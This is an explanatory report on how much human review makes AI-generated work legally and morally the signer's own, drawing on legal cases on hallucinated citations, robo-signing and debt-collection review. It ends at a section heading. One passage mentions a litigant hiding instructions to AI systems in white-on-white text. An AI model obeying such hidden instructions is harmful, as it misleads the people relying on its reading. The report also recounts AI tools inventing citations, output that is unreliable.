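# How much human review makes AI work legally and morally the reviewer's own

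## What it means for work to be someone's own

People increasingly sign, file, seal, publish or approve work that an AI system produced, and courts, licensing boards, customers and readers usually treat that work as the signer's. Attribution means treating a piece of work or a decision as a particular person's in order to assign liability, discipline or credit, or to establish who made the decision. Attributing work to someone who didn't write it is an old practice. Senior lawyers sign what juniors drafted, and ministers publish what civil servants wrote. With AI, though, one person can approve far more in a day than they could read, and lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about how much reading, checking or directing the signer must do before the work counts as theirs.

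South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy around the end of March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Two weeks later, News24 reported that at least six of the 67 references in the 86-page document were fictitious. Some cited real journals, whose editors confirmed that they had never published the articles, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft. He thought the likeliest cause was that somebody had put in references from an AI system and not checked them properly. He did not present this as a finding, and it covers only the citations.

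The argument then turned to whose failure it was. Malatsi promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research* reports that Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee for his field, told him to stop looking for a scapegoat and to reissue the policy once he had a product he could take full ownership of. By September Malatsi was defending his own part, saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft on (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). But he admitted that they had not scrutinised the bibliography, and Whitehead (2026) used that admission as a headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

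### Four questions in one

Malatsi and Diko could both be right, because "whose work is it?" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

Liability is about who pays when the work does harm. Accountability is about who must answer for the work to a court, licensing board, parliament or military commander, and who may face discipline. Ownership is about whose name goes on the work, and who may sell it or stop others from copying it. The remaining question is whose judgement determined the work's content and the form in which it went out.

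Liability was barely an issue in the South African case because a draft for comment binds nobody. Diko held the minister, Malatsi, accountable, and Malatsi held his drafters accountable. He had also stood to get credit for what Schutters calls a landmark moment in his political legacy. The decision to publish belonged at least partly to the Cabinet, which later also approved the withdrawal, as SAnews reported in *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

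One person can easily have some of these and lack others. For example, a police officer might sign a report first drafted by Draft One, a product from the police supplier Axon that turns body-camera audio into text. The officer is accountable for the report and will have to defend it under cross-examination. But if it leads to a wrongful arrest, the city that employs the officer may well pay. It is even less clear who decided what the report includes. Stanley (2026) points out in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a company selling both the drafting software and other police technology has an interest in how the reports describe its products.

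A politician with a ghostwritten memoir is in nearly the opposite position. The politician gets the credit, probably receives the royalties, and faces the lawsuit if the book defames somebody, but the ghostwriter chose most of the words.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a required sign-off from a veto by the causal role each gives a person. When sign-off is required, no output takes effect until a person approves it. With a veto, the output goes ahead by default, but a person can step in to prevent or alter it. On this account, anyone whose sign-off the process requires is a necessary part of the decision, however routine the signing has become. That is a low bar, and Baum and Laux add that people in either role also need the capacity, information and authority to make it effective. A Cabinet that approves a policy with little scrutiny has helped to cause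 its publication, even if nobody there exercised judgement about the references.

### Five levels of review

Most of the disagreement about attribution concerns what the person did before approving. A scale of five levels makes the answers comparable.

- Level 0, released unread. The work goes out without any person having read it, whether or not it carries somebody's name. Claude Ship, a service that Anthropic launched in beta in November 2026, makes this possible for software: its AI agents review code changes, fix them and grant approvals according to a policy, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, describes. If the policy asks for no human reader, there need not be one. Anthropic itself warns that the service may miss bugs and security flaws, according to Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.
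- Level 1, glanced at. The person looks at the surface: the format, the length, a summary, a row of green ticks. The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes programmers who approve an agent's code because it looks correct and the tests pass.
- Level 2, read for plausibility. The person reads the work through and asks whether it makes sense, going only by what they already know. Malatsi's account of his own side's review fits here. An invented article in a real journal survives this kind of reading easily, because it is plausible.
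- Level 3, checked independently against sources. The person goes outside the work and compares it with something the AI system did not produce. The South African references reached this level only after publication, when the journals' editors confirmed that the articles did not exist.
- Level 4, directed and revised from the start. The person sets the aim and the structure, steers the work while it takes shape and reworks the result. An engineer does this by writing a detailed specification, correcting the AI system's first design and rewriting the parts that miss the point. One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that the quality of the specification now passes straight into the code, since a language model does not push back on a weak one as an experienced engineer would.

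The step from level 2 to level 3 is probably the one people most often wrongly think they have taken. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a case in which opposing lawyers found 39 discrepancies in AI-generated court transcripts by getting a second transcript from an independent source and comparing the two. Hopkins writes that nobody spotted the problem by looking harder at the same document.

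The scale measures what a person did but not how well they did it, so an expert reading at level 2 may catch more than a novice checking at level 3. Different parts of one piece of work can also be at different levels. If someone directs a report closely from the first outline but never opens any of the references, the argument is at level 4 and the bibliography is at level 1 or 2.

### Nominal and substantive review

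Nominal review is a recorded human approval that had little chance of changing the result. Every approval at level 0 or 1 is nominal. Many level 2 approvals are too, because reading alone cannot reveal the errors that matter in those cases. A review is substantive if the reviewer has the knowledge, information, time and authority to find errors and change the result.

Both definitions depend on how likely a review is to catch mistakes, not on whether it catches any. A substantive review may find no mistakes because there were none, and a bored official may happen to glance at the one page that has a mistake.

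Each of the four conditions can fail while the other three hold. A reviewer without the relevant knowledge can read every line without understanding it. A reviewer with an hour for a hundred files lacks time, and a junior employee who finds an error but cannot hold back the release lacks authority. A lack of information is less obvious. Hopkins mentions a litigant who hid instructions to AI systems in white text on a white background, so a person and an AI system opening the same file would have read different text.

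Hopkins also raises a practical point that the four conditions leave out. An approval has to stay attached to the version the reviewer approved, because a careful correction protects nobody if the uncorrected draft goes out instead. A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that this had happened to him.

Even a reviewer who has all four can fall short because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. A conscientious person with plenty of time may still assume the output is right and read to confirm it. Polished output probably makes this worse. The developers in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* described code that had correct syntax and was coherent line by line but did not fit the larger system, which the paper calls false correctness.

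### Why the question presses in December 2026

AI-produced work has grown much faster than the number of people available to read it, and the gap is easiest to measure in software. Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that AI generated about a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by late 2025 and about 75% by the company's latest count, with engineers reviewing the output. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude now writes more than 80% of production code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If each line still took as long to read, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on review would now need a full eight-hour day.

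Individual cases are more extreme. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January that he had shipped 27 code changes on one day and 22 on the next, all written entirely by Claude (Fortune, 2026). Over a ten-hour day, 27 changes would average about 22 minutes each, including the time spent requesting each change and waiting for it. Some were no doubt tiny, and the count alone does not show how closely he read them.

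Reading code has not sped up as much as generating it. One developer in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* estimated that reviewing an AI system's one-shot implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), one programmer felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after twice as long writing code. Several programmers in that collection thought this was partly because nobody formed an intention behind the code, so the reviewer has to reconstruct its purpose and has no colleague to ask. These are opinions and small samples, but they all suggest that reviewing AI-generated code is demanding.

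*The End of Code Review* goes further, arguing that human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance and that organisations should stop relying on it. Hopkins is less drastic. He observes that if a tool saves ten minutes of drafting and an experienced colleague then spends fifteen minutes checking the result, the work has moved to the colleague. That may still be sensible, as long as the organisation knows who is doing the checking.

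In research, the volume of AI-assisted work is harder to interpret. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that by the end of December 2025, almost 90% of the papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. Estimates vary widely with the method used. For 2024, this paper's method gives 52% of full papers, while earlier studies that counted telltale words gave 12% to 16%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) notes that scientists typically use language models to improve their own text rather than to generate whole passages, so much of that 90% may sit at level 4.

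Invented references are a better sign of missing review. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that there were 146,932 of them in four large collections of papers in 2025, extrapolating the trend through August to the end of the year. If this is roughly right, authors put their names to well over a hundred thousand references that no co-author, referee or editor had successfully checked against a source.

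There is less data on other professions. Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of Michigan police departments use AI to help write reports. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, covers a survey in which more than six in ten financial professionals said they believe an AI-generated error has reached work for clients. The survey measures suspected errors, not confirmed ones, though the respondents are the people who send the work out.

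### The views in dispute

The simplest view is that whoever signs the work takes it on, whether or not they read it. A more demanding view, familiar from the licensed professions, is that a professional must use their own judgement on each item. Engineers who seal designs work under a stricter standard still, which requires the reviewer to have directed the work as it took shape. In copyright and patent law, the prevailing view is that only a creative contribution counts, so checking alone, however careful, gives the reviewer no claim. A view from data-protection law is that a decision is a person's only if they were able to change the outcome. Moral philosophers ask when a reviewer can rightly take the praise and blame for work they have checked. In the debate on autonomous weapons, many hold that understanding a system, limiting it and being able to stop it matter more than approving what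 it does. Some critics think nominal review is itself harmful, because it misleads the people who rely on the approval.

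## The view that a signature is enough

On the simplest view, someone who signs or releases work at level 0 is just as responsible for it as someone at level 4, but has taken a bigger risk.

The best argument for treating a signature as enough is that it is easier to prove than reading. If attribution depended on how carefully the signer had read, every dispute about bad work would start with an argument over how long they had spent reading it. A court would have to decide whether, say, the four seconds that one debt-collection lawyer spent on a complaint were enough. The signer would hold most of the evidence and have a strong motive to exaggerate. Worse, the most careless signers would have the best defence, since they could argue that work they had never opened was not theirs.

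Another argument for this view concerns incentives. Someone who has to pay for every error will look for the cheapest way to avoid errors, which may be reading every line, checking a sample, running a second AI system over the draft or refusing to sign. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a duty of care makes people careful each time they act but leaves them free to act as often as they like, while liability for all the harm they cause also gives them a reason to act less often. Under a care standard, a manager who approves 500 AI-drafted letters a day isn't liable as long as each letter gets the required review. Under full liability, each approval adds to the risk of having to pay, so the manager may decide to approve fewer. The argument assumes that the harm comes to light and that the signer can pay for it.

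### Bound without reading

Contract law has long treated a signature as enough. Under what lawyers call the "duty to read", signers bear the risk of whatever a document contains, although nobody can sue them for failing to read it. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner had signed an order for a cigarette machine that did not work, and the small print excluded her claim. Lord Justice Scrutton held her to it, calling it "wholly immaterial" whether a signer has read the document. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Upton v. Tribilcock* (1875) that contracts would be worth very little if people could escape them by pleading that they had not read them. Courts make exceptions for fraud, misrepresentation and grossly unfair terms, but these mostly depend on what the other side did, and having only skimmed the document is not a defence.

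US law extends this to contracts that no person has seen. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 (in West Virginia's code, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*), electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. For example, if a company programs its stock system to reorder parts when supplies run low, an order that no employee has seen can bind the company. The company shows the intention a contract requires by deciding to set up and use the system. So level 0 is enough for a contract to exist, though other law determines its terms.

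The same Act gives more protection against a person's mistake than against a machine's. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from an automated system can undo the order if the system gave them no chance to correct the error, they report it promptly, and they have not benefited from the goods. A company whose own system orders 1,000 by mistake cannot use that provision and would usually have to rely on the general law of mistake.

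A company may also have to answer for statements that nobody signed. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the lower fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but its reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

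The decision is narrower than the view it seems to support. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to prove that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Rivers found that it had not, but he did not explain what care would have been enough, and Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a defence, but under the pure signature view it would have none. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially.

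### What a certifying signature asserts

Signing a contract commits the signer to its terms, whereas a certification is a statement about what the signer has done or knows. It can be false even when everything else in the document is right.

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the best-known example. A lawyer must sign every paper that goes to the court, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer. Anyone who signs, files or later argues from the paper certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims and denials have a basis in evidence. If an opponent objects, the signer normally has 21 days to withdraw the paper before the opponent can ask the court for sanctions. A judge can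 also order the signer to explain without waiting for an objection. Any sanction must go no further than is needed to deter a repeat.

What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the case. The committee that drafted the 1983 version mentioned how much time the signer had and whether they had to rely on a client or another lawyer. *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991) gives a sense of the minimum. A directory publisher accused a rival of copying and offered as proof ten listings in which it claimed to have planted errors. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the companies listed and found nothing wrong in nine of the ten. The Supreme Court upheld sanctions against the publisher, which had itself signed papers in the case. On the report's scale, the publisher failed to reach level 3, which would have taken an hour. Looking up a cited case takes a few minutes, so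 a lawyer who has not done it will struggle to argue that the inquiry was reasonable.

The duty is also personal. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a signing lawyer cannot leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or partner, because by signing, the lawyer also certifies that they have applied their own judgement. A 1993 amendment normally makes the law firm jointly responsible but does not release the signer.

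The US patent office has a similar rule, 37 CFR 11.18. Patent lawyers and agents must sign their filings personally, and whoever presents a paper certifies that statements made from their own knowledge are true, that they believe the rest, and that they have made a reasonable inquiry. In April 2024 guidance on AI tools, the office allowed AI drafting but told signers they must still review the draft, and that relying on the tool's accuracy does not count as a reasonable inquiry. It also warned against filing long AI-compiled lists of earlier patents and publications that nobody has reviewed. If a signer breaks the rule, the office can strike the paper, end the proceeding or refer the person for discipline.

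Everyone who contributes code to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The kernel's policy on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents to add this line, on the grounds that only humans can legally give the certification. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign off and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

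The sign-off covers where the code came from, not whether it works. The duty to review comes from the policy around it, so a contributor could submit unread code with a true certification and still break the rules.

### Whether liability makes people check

Lawyers who file briefs with invented cases are the closest thing to a test of the incentive argument. Rule 11 sets a standard for review, but nobody checks before a brief is filed whether the lawyer has met it. A lawyer deciding whether to check citations therefore faces much the same choice as one who is liable for errors but not required to review the work.

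In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion with a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One had done the research. The other signed the brief and told the judge that he had read the draft mainly for style and flow, which is level 2 at best. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the pair stood by them and submitted purported copies, also generated by ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith, citing their "acts of conscious avoidance". He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and made them write to the judges named on the fake opinions. Federal judges in New York who raise such a matter unprompted generally cannot impose sanctions for carelessness alone, so signing without checking the cases was not enough by itself.

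The case made headlines around the world, and many similar cases followed. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

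Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data, analysed the database in October and found 587 US entries involving a lawyer. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The median of those payments, which include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, was $3,000.

Suppose that checking a brief's citations takes two hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour. With a $3,000 fine, skipping the check loses money on average only if the chance of being caught and fined is above one in five. Damage to the lawyer's reputation or licence makes the real penalty larger, but by how much is hard to say.

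The heaviest penalties are far more serious:

- The largest payment in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers there had deleted fake cases from a brief but kept the legal claims that rested on them, which the court called a cover-up.
- In Canada, an expert described a $31,150 costs order as the country's highest, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).
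- A New York federal judge ended a case over one lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. Ending a case can also hurt the client, who had no part in checking the brief.
- In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers for six months. They had admitted not vetting citations from unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*.
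- Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026, for dishonesty about four invented cases and for neglecting other clients.

Courts often punish lawyers more for lying about a brief than for failing to read it. The Ninth Circuit wrote that lighter sanctions might have been enough if the two lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first moved to correct the brief. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Rewarding candour makes sense for a court that wants errors corrected quickly, but it also lowers the penalty for filing an unread brief if the lawyer is ready to confess.

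The Ohio case shows that having a signer to answer for the work does little for the people owed money if the signer cannot or will not pay. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the lawyer owed more than $647,000 in judgments, mostly for malpractice towards a couple with a roofing dispute. She had agreed to pay off a $7,500 federal penalty for the invented cases at $250 a month, but had made no payments by the time of her disciplinary hearing.

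Some lawyers did not check properly even after being caught. In June 2026, Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

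### Whether the flow has slowed

It probably has. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, according to Robert. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases.

The most recent figures are likely to rise, however. The database has grown by about 1,620 since Bloomberg Government's count, while the four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, Charlotin has added at least 230 older decisions this year, and he will presumably find more from recent months. The decline is also recent and doesn't show in the annual totals. Vaquill counted 207 US entries involving lawyers for all of 2025 and 361 for 2026 by 12 October.

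Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the drafts have improved and the signers may be reading no more than before. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* offers some evidence against him. It found that although models are getting better at checking citations, free and cheap ones are probably not inventing less in legal work. That matters most for people without a lawyer, who account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64% of confirmed or suspected incidents to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers.

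A defender of the signature view could accept Charlotin's explanation and still claim a success. On this view, people who must sign will find the most efficient way to avoid errors, even if that isn't reading the work. Buying a better tool or an automatic citation checker may be that way. The weak point is that signers have reason to fix only the errors that others are likely to catch. Anyone can discover in minutes that a case does not exist, but only a careful opponent will notice that a real case has been misdescribed.

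Overall, the record suggests that liability reliably provides someone to blame but much less reliably leads people to review the work. The record cannot show how many more invented cases there would have been without liability. Experiments on accountability give more direct evidence on that question.

### When the signature itself is false

The robo-signing scandal, which broke in 2010, poses a harder problem for the view. Employees of large US mortgage companies had been signing foreclosure affidavits in bulk. Lenders used these sworn statements to prove without a trial that a homeowner was in default, and the signer had to swear to the facts from personal knowledge. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. At that rate, he signed about one a minute during eight-hour working days, without checking the records he swore he knew.

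Those signatures meant that someone could be held responsible. Signers risked prosecution for false swearing, a Maine judge set aside a ruling that rested on one of the GMAC employee's affidavits, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion. But the courts wanted the affidavits because a judge deciding whether to let a lender take a house needs to know whether the debt is real, and an affidavit helps only if the person swearing it has checked. The signers' statements of personal knowledge were false even though many of the debts probably were real, as the lenders argued.

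Defenders have two replies. The first is that robo-signing was a failure of enforcement, since the false statements were already unlawful and the signatures helped investigators trace them. This is fair, but the investigations came after many families had lost their homes. The second is that the wording was at fault. If nobody will check the facts, the document should not claim that somebody has, and the lender should promise to pay for any error instead. That would be more honest, and it might be enough for a disputed invoice, but it would not help a judge who has to rule on a foreclosure before anyone has found an error.

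### When the signed version is not the approved one

A person can also review carefully and still sign the wrong document, as the Florida lawyer mentioned earlier said he did in *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*. If his account is true, he reached level 3 by removing the fabricated authorities, but the court never received the corrected document.

On the signature view, he must answer for what was filed because he signed it. That view is reasonable about liability, because the court and the other side could rely only on the filing, but it is plainly wrong about what he approved.

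Electronic filing makes it easy for this mismatch to occur. In US federal courts, a lawyer's name in the signature block counts as a signature once the paper is filed through their account with their authorisation. The name may have been in the template before the first draft was written, so nobody has to sign after reading the paper. The Linux kernel partly implements the fix that Hopkins recommends. Its version-control software, Git, computes an identifier for each change from both the code and the message containing the sign-off, so altering either one changes the identifier.

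Some courts have responded to invented citations by making the certification more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an AI certification rule but declined to adopt one. A specific certificate is easier to disprove, because an opponent can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, without a long argument about whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable. Sceptics can point out that Rule 11 already covers invented cases, and that a lawyer who signs a brief unread can sign another certificate unread too.

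## The view that each item needs professional judgement

The robo-signers' affidavits were false because each contained a sworn claim to personal knowledge that the signer lacked. On a view familiar from the licensed professions, a professional who signs a document makes a similar claim even if the document doesn't state it. A lawyer who signs a lawsuit, or a doctor who signs a refusal to pay for treatment, tells the recipient that someone qualified has considered this particular case. If no one qualified has, the signature is a false statement, even if the lawsuit or refusal turns out to be justified.

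The best case for this view starts from the reason for licensing. Most people cannot judge legal or medical work themselves, so the state limits who may do it, and the public relies on a licensed person's name instead. The name therefore changes what people do. A debtor who would argue with a collection agency may pay when the demand comes from a lawyer, and a patient may accept a doctor's refusal without appealing. The signature view depends on errors coming to light so that the signer can be held responsible, but people who give in early may never find out that there was an error.

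Unusual cases are another reason to review each item. If a standard procedure gets 98 cases out of 100 right, its low error rate does not help the two people whose cases it was not designed for. Someone has to look at each case to find those two, or at least think hard about how to identify them.

### Four seconds on one lawsuit

This view is developed in most detail in US debt-collection law, where it is called meaningful attorney involvement. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans false or misleading statements in collecting consumer debts, including falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. Courts have read this to mean that a lawyer's signature implies that a lawyer has applied professional judgement to that case.

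The four-second review mentioned earlier comes from *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), a case under this Act that Judge Kevin McNulty decided. Midland Funding, a debt buyer, acquired Bock's credit card debt and hired Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey law firm specialising in collection. The firm wrote to Bock in September 2011 demanding $8,021.57 and sued him the next month.

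Almost everything before the lawsuit happened without a lawyer. Midland sent the firm a data file with Bock's name, address, balance and recent payments. Staff checked it for missing items, and software screened out debtors who had died, gone bankrupt or had no verifiable address. When Bock had not answered the letter after 35 days, other staff checked that the time limit for suing had not passed and that the firm would be suing in the right county. They then filled in a standard form to generate the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

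The complaint then reached Ralph Gulko, the one lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints. One of his monitors showed the complaint, and the other showed the client's basic data and any warning flags. If the two matched and nothing looked odd, he typed "GD", for "good", which generated his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing. Computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected 10. He averaged 300 to 400 a day and sometimes reached 1,000.

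If he had spent a full eight-hour day on those 673 complaints, he would have had about 43 seconds for each. At four seconds each, he would have finished them all in 45 minutes. The body of Bock's complaint is about 70 words long, and most people need 15 to 20 seconds to read that much. Forty-three seconds would have been enough to read it once and compare the figures, but not to open another document.

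The firm had filled in the complaint from the same client data that Gulko compared it with, so a match between the two screens showed only that the data had been copied correctly. The comparison was therefore not an independent check, which would be level 3 on the report's scale. Nobody at the firm had seen Bock's credit card agreement or the document that supposedly transferred the debt to Midland, although the complaint's first claim was that Midland owned the account. The complaint also used the form's "defendant(s)" where it needed a possessive, so one sentence seemed to make the bank a defendant. This was level 1 review, though not entirely a formality, since Gulko did stop ten complaints.

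Bock answered the lawsuit himself and asked for evidence of the debt. He later settled for $3,000, and he sued the law firm in federal court while that case was still open. McNulty ruled for Bock. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer who signs it has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made enough of a reasonable inquiry to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim. McNulty took this standard from Rule 11 and its New Jersey equivalent, but the wrong was misleading the debtor, not breaking a court rule.

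McNulty wrote that there was "nothing wrong with" relying on computers and non-lawyers, because the Act "does not mandate drudgery". He declined to name a minimum amount of review, saying only that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it".

### What happened on appeal

The law firm appealed, and the judges seemed uneasy about where a ruling for Bock might lead. At the hearing in November 2015, one of them asked Bock's lawyer, "Aren't we skating on some thin ice?", according to Troutman Sanders, a law firm that followed the case. The judges never decided the question, because the Supreme Court had meanwhile ruled that people can sue in federal court over a broken statute only if they suffered a concrete harm. The appeals court sent the case back for McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered one, as Judge Marjorie Rendell explained in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v.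 Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2016).

McNulty's second opinion in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2017) restored the judgment, with the $1,000 in damages that the parties had agreed. It rejected the firm's argument that Bock had lost nothing because he did not deny owing the money, and that a poor review harmed only the client who had paid for it. McNulty wrote that a debtor has no right to a lawyer's review but does have a right to the truth about whether one took place. A debtor who wrongly believes that a lawyer has studied the claim may hire a lawyer in response or, if they cannot afford one, accept a bad settlement.

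This is the clearest statement of the view in any of the cases, but it has a limit. If the wrong is only the false implication, a professional could avoid it by truthfully saying that nobody had reviewed the case. Pressler's first letter to Bock did say that, but Bock based his claim on the lawsuit, not the letter. McNulty compared law firm letters with such disclaimers to Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe". In *Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay* (2011), the same appeals court had given no weight to a similar disclaimer on the back of a law firm's letter, because the front implied the opposite.

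Bock's victory may be hard to repeat because the Supreme Court tightened the requirement of concrete harm in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A debtor who owed the money and did nothing differently because of the signature could now struggle to sue in federal court. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act, proposed in 2019 to protect lawyers who had personally reviewed a filing and the information behind it, but left this protection out of its final rule. Courts therefore still decide how much review is enough.

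### From rented letterheads to real glances

The doctrine began with a much easier case, *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993). A collection agency sent about a million letters a year for a magazine publisher, on a lawyer's letterhead and with a copy of his signature. The lawyer had approved the form letter and the computer procedure but had seen neither the debtors' files nor the letters that went out. The court held that each signature implied that he had formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case, and that mass-produced letters with a lawyer's signature would nearly always mislead.

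*Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002) was a closer case because the lawyer took part in the review. His firm loaded a creditor's data into its system and checked it for gaps and bankruptcies. He then went through nearly all the printouts himself, spending perhaps a few seconds on each. The court called this a "veneer" of compliance. He had looked for errors in the data but had not formed his own view on whether each debt was valid.

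In *Lesher*, the court that later heard Bock's appeal adopted the same reasoning, and McNulty extended it from letters to lawsuits. He had one close precedent, *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009). The New York judge in that case held that the lawyer should at least have looked at the credit card agreement and the store's own file on the debtor, and that another lawyer's earlier review could not replace his own. McNulty preferred a more general principle that later courts could fill in.

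### The firm's defence

Pressler argued that consumer debt cases are simple and nearly identical, so lawyers can apply their judgement when designing the process. Lawyers had designed its checks, and little was left to decide by the time a complaint reached Gulko. The outcome seemed to support this argument. According to insideARM, a trade publication for debt collectors, the firm's lawyer said at the hearing that it had sued the right person for the right amount in the right venue. He also warned that courts would end up second-guessing lawyers even in cases the lawyers had won.

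The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Federal Trade Commission (2015) replied in a brief supporting Bock. They agreed that a lawyer may delegate part of the review to a paralegal or a computer program, as long as the lawyer makes the final judgement that a valid debt exists. But the firm checked for missing fields, deaths and bankruptcies, none of which showed that the balance was right or that Midland owned the debt. The data had passed from the bank to one debt buyer and then to Midland before the firm received it, and important account information can go missing when debts are sold. The regulators also cited a study in which more than 60% of collection lawsuits ended in dismissal when the debtor turned up, which suggests that many of the lawyers had not been ready to prove their claims.

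The regulators had the stronger case on the facts, but whether each item needs professional judgement is less settled. In *CFPB v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis* (2018), a federal judge in Ohio ruled for a collection firm whose lawyers had not reviewed each account before its letters went out, finding that they had been meaningfully involved in the process as a whole. McNulty also wrote that the four seconds might have mattered less if Gulko had learned in some other way what the card agreement and the transfer documents contained.

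An AI system could now read the agreement and every transfer document and give the lawyer a one-paragraph report on the gaps. A lawyer who spent perhaps a minute reading that report and deciding whether to sue would be exercising a kind of judgement that Gulko never did. Whether this would satisfy McNulty's test probably depends on whether the lawyer had good reason to trust the report. The regulators likewise said that relying on client data may sometimes be reasonable, but that a lawyer has to decide whether it is.

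### Doctors who sign refusals

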